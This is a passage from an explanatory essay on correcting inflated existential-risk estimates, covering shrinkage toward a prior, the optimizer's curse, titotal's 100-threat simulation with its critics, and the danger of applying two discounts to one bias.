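The formula can also reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose an estimate of 0.1% for nuclear war has errors of only one order of magnitude, so that its α is 0.5. That estimate shrinks to about one in 32,000, which is higher than the one in 100,000 for the threat that started at 10%. But this assumes that the true risks of both threats come from the same distribution. Someone who thinks a new technology could be far more dangerous than any weapon would reject that assumption.

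Ben-Haim asks where the distributions come from, which is hard to know. With a prior of one in a thousand and the same spreads, the 10% estimate would shrink to 0.25% instead of one in 100,000. With the original prior but the spreads reversed, so that true risks vary by two orders of magnitude and errors by one, it would shrink only to 1%.

The earlier adjustment for self-selected specialists is also a form of shrinkage, with the outsiders' estimate as the prior and α equal to one minus the share of the gap removed. The dramatic results in this area come mainly from the prior. With an α of 0.2, the specialists' 20% falls to about 3% if the prior is the outsiders' 2%, and to about one in 90,000 if the prior is one in a million.

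Organisers can avoid some of this dependence by collecting a second estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that if people choose an option using one set of unbiased estimates, then value it using a second set with independent errors, the overestimate disappears on average. One panel could therefore choose the threats to study, and another could estimate them. The second panel would have to make its estimates without relying on the first panel's reasoning, which is hard to arrange for a subject as widely discussed as AI.

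### A simulation with 100 threats

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, June 2026) used a simulation to estimate how large the curse might be for existential risk. Each run had 100 threats, whose true probabilities followed a power law starting at one in ten million. One threat in ten had at least ten times that minimum probability, and one in a hundred had at least a hundred times. The simulation then multiplied or divided each probability by a random error with a spread of two orders of magnitude, which roughly matches how much experts disagree.

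Over several thousand runs, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was too high by a median factor of more than 50,000. In one run, the top-ranked threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of ending humanity, but its true probability was 0.00002%. With only ten threats, the median factor was about 1,000. Each extra order of magnitude in the spread of errors multiplied the overestimate by about 100.

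The most important assumption is the distribution of true risks. Under this power law, the chance that a threat's true probability is at least 1% is one in 100,000, so the chance that at least one of 100 threats is that dangerous is about one in a thousand. The simulation therefore makes it nearly certain that no threat is as dangerous as many specialists believe AI to be, and almost every estimate above 1% must be an error. A commenter, Jack_S, made this objection and added that the model doesn't let people correct their estimates as evidence arrives.

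Lowering the power law's exponent from 2 to 1.5, with the same minimum, raises the chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% from 0.1% to 27%. Another commenter objected that the true risks varied too little and the errors too much, so titotal reran the simulation with the 1.5 exponent and a smaller error spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The median overestimate fell to a factor of more than 100, which is still serious but several hundred times smaller than before.

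titotal chose the power law because earthquakes, wars and many other dangers roughly follow one, usually with an exponent between 2 and 3. But those patterns describe how large and small events of one kind compare, such as large and small earthquakes. They don't describe how earthquakes compare with pandemics or AI, as titotal acknowledges. No record of human extinctions exists that could settle the question.

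The assumed errors may also be too large. titotal points out that answers to some survey questions span 11 orders of magnitude, but that is the distance between the most extreme individual answers. Averaging the estimates of 100 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, would reduce an error spread of two orders of magnitude to 1.1. In the shrinkage example, the 10% estimate would then become about one in 5,000 instead of one in 100,000.

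The simulation gives people who rank very uncertain threats good reason to expect that their top estimate is too high. They can't use it to work out how much too high, because reasonable inputs give answers that differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Estimates that need no further cut

Shrinkage corrects estimates that ignore the prior, but some forecasters have already taken the prior into account. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if each estimate is the posterior mean under a correct prior, the highest estimate has an expected overestimate of zero, however many options there were. Shrinking it further would make it too low.

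The proof requires the prior to match the real distribution of values. A forecaster who thinks true risks vary more than they do will shrink their estimate too little, leaving some of the overestimate. titotal doubts that anyone who lowered an estimate out of modesty has lowered it by the right amount. That is probably true, but they may have lowered it too much or too little, so the estimate could need adjusting in either direction.

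How much to shrink an estimate depends partly on how the forecaster reached it. Someone who started from how rarely catastrophes happen, then moved up because of evidence about AI, has already used a prior. Superforecasters often work this way, so their 2% usually needs little or no shrinkage. Someone who multiplied the probabilities of several steps in an argument may not have considered how often such arguments turn out to be wrong, so their estimate is more likely to need shrinkage.

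### Two discounts for one bias

The easiest mistake with these methods is to apply two of them to the same error. Suppose a newspaper has already moved the specialists' 20% halfway towards the outsiders' 2% in log odds, and reports 7%. A reader then halves the remaining gap because the specialists chose their own field, and gets 4%. Together, the two adjustments remove three quarters of the original gap, although the reader believes that selection explains only half of it.

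Such discounts are easy to miss when people make them privately, as the reader of Sempere's post did in lowering an estimate to near 5%. A survey could help reveal them by asking respondents for two estimates, one based on their own reading of the arguments and one that also takes other people's opinions into account.

Selection among people and selection among threats can also result from the same error. titotal suggests that a few early thinkers overestimated the danger from AI, and that their community then attracted people who agreed and passed the estimate on. If so, the original mistake explains both later specialists' high estimates and AI's place at the top of the list of threats, and a reader should discount for it only once. Jack_S replied that the arguments had persuaded people from separate intellectual traditions, including Geoffrey Hinton and Chinese academics, to worry about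 AI. If he is right, the two kinds of selection are more separate, but there is less reason for a large discount of either kind.

When the errors are partly separate, a reader can apply both corrections, but the second should account only for the error left after the first. Suppose again that errors have a spread of two orders of magnitude (a variance of 4), and that true risks have a spread of one order of magnitude around a prior of one in a million. If selection among people causes half of the error variance, reducing the specialists' 20% to 7% leaves an error variance of 2, so α is 1/(1+2), or a third, instead of 0.2. The second correction then shrinks the 7% to about one in 25,000. Using the old α would give about one in 110,000, which is more than four times too low.

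Before applying any correction, it helps to write down which error it should remove and what may already have removed that error. Survey weights, a forecaster's modesty, the outsiders' low starting point and a formal prior can all correct for the same tendency to overestimate. If a reader can't name an error that the earlier corrections missed, the next correction should be zero.
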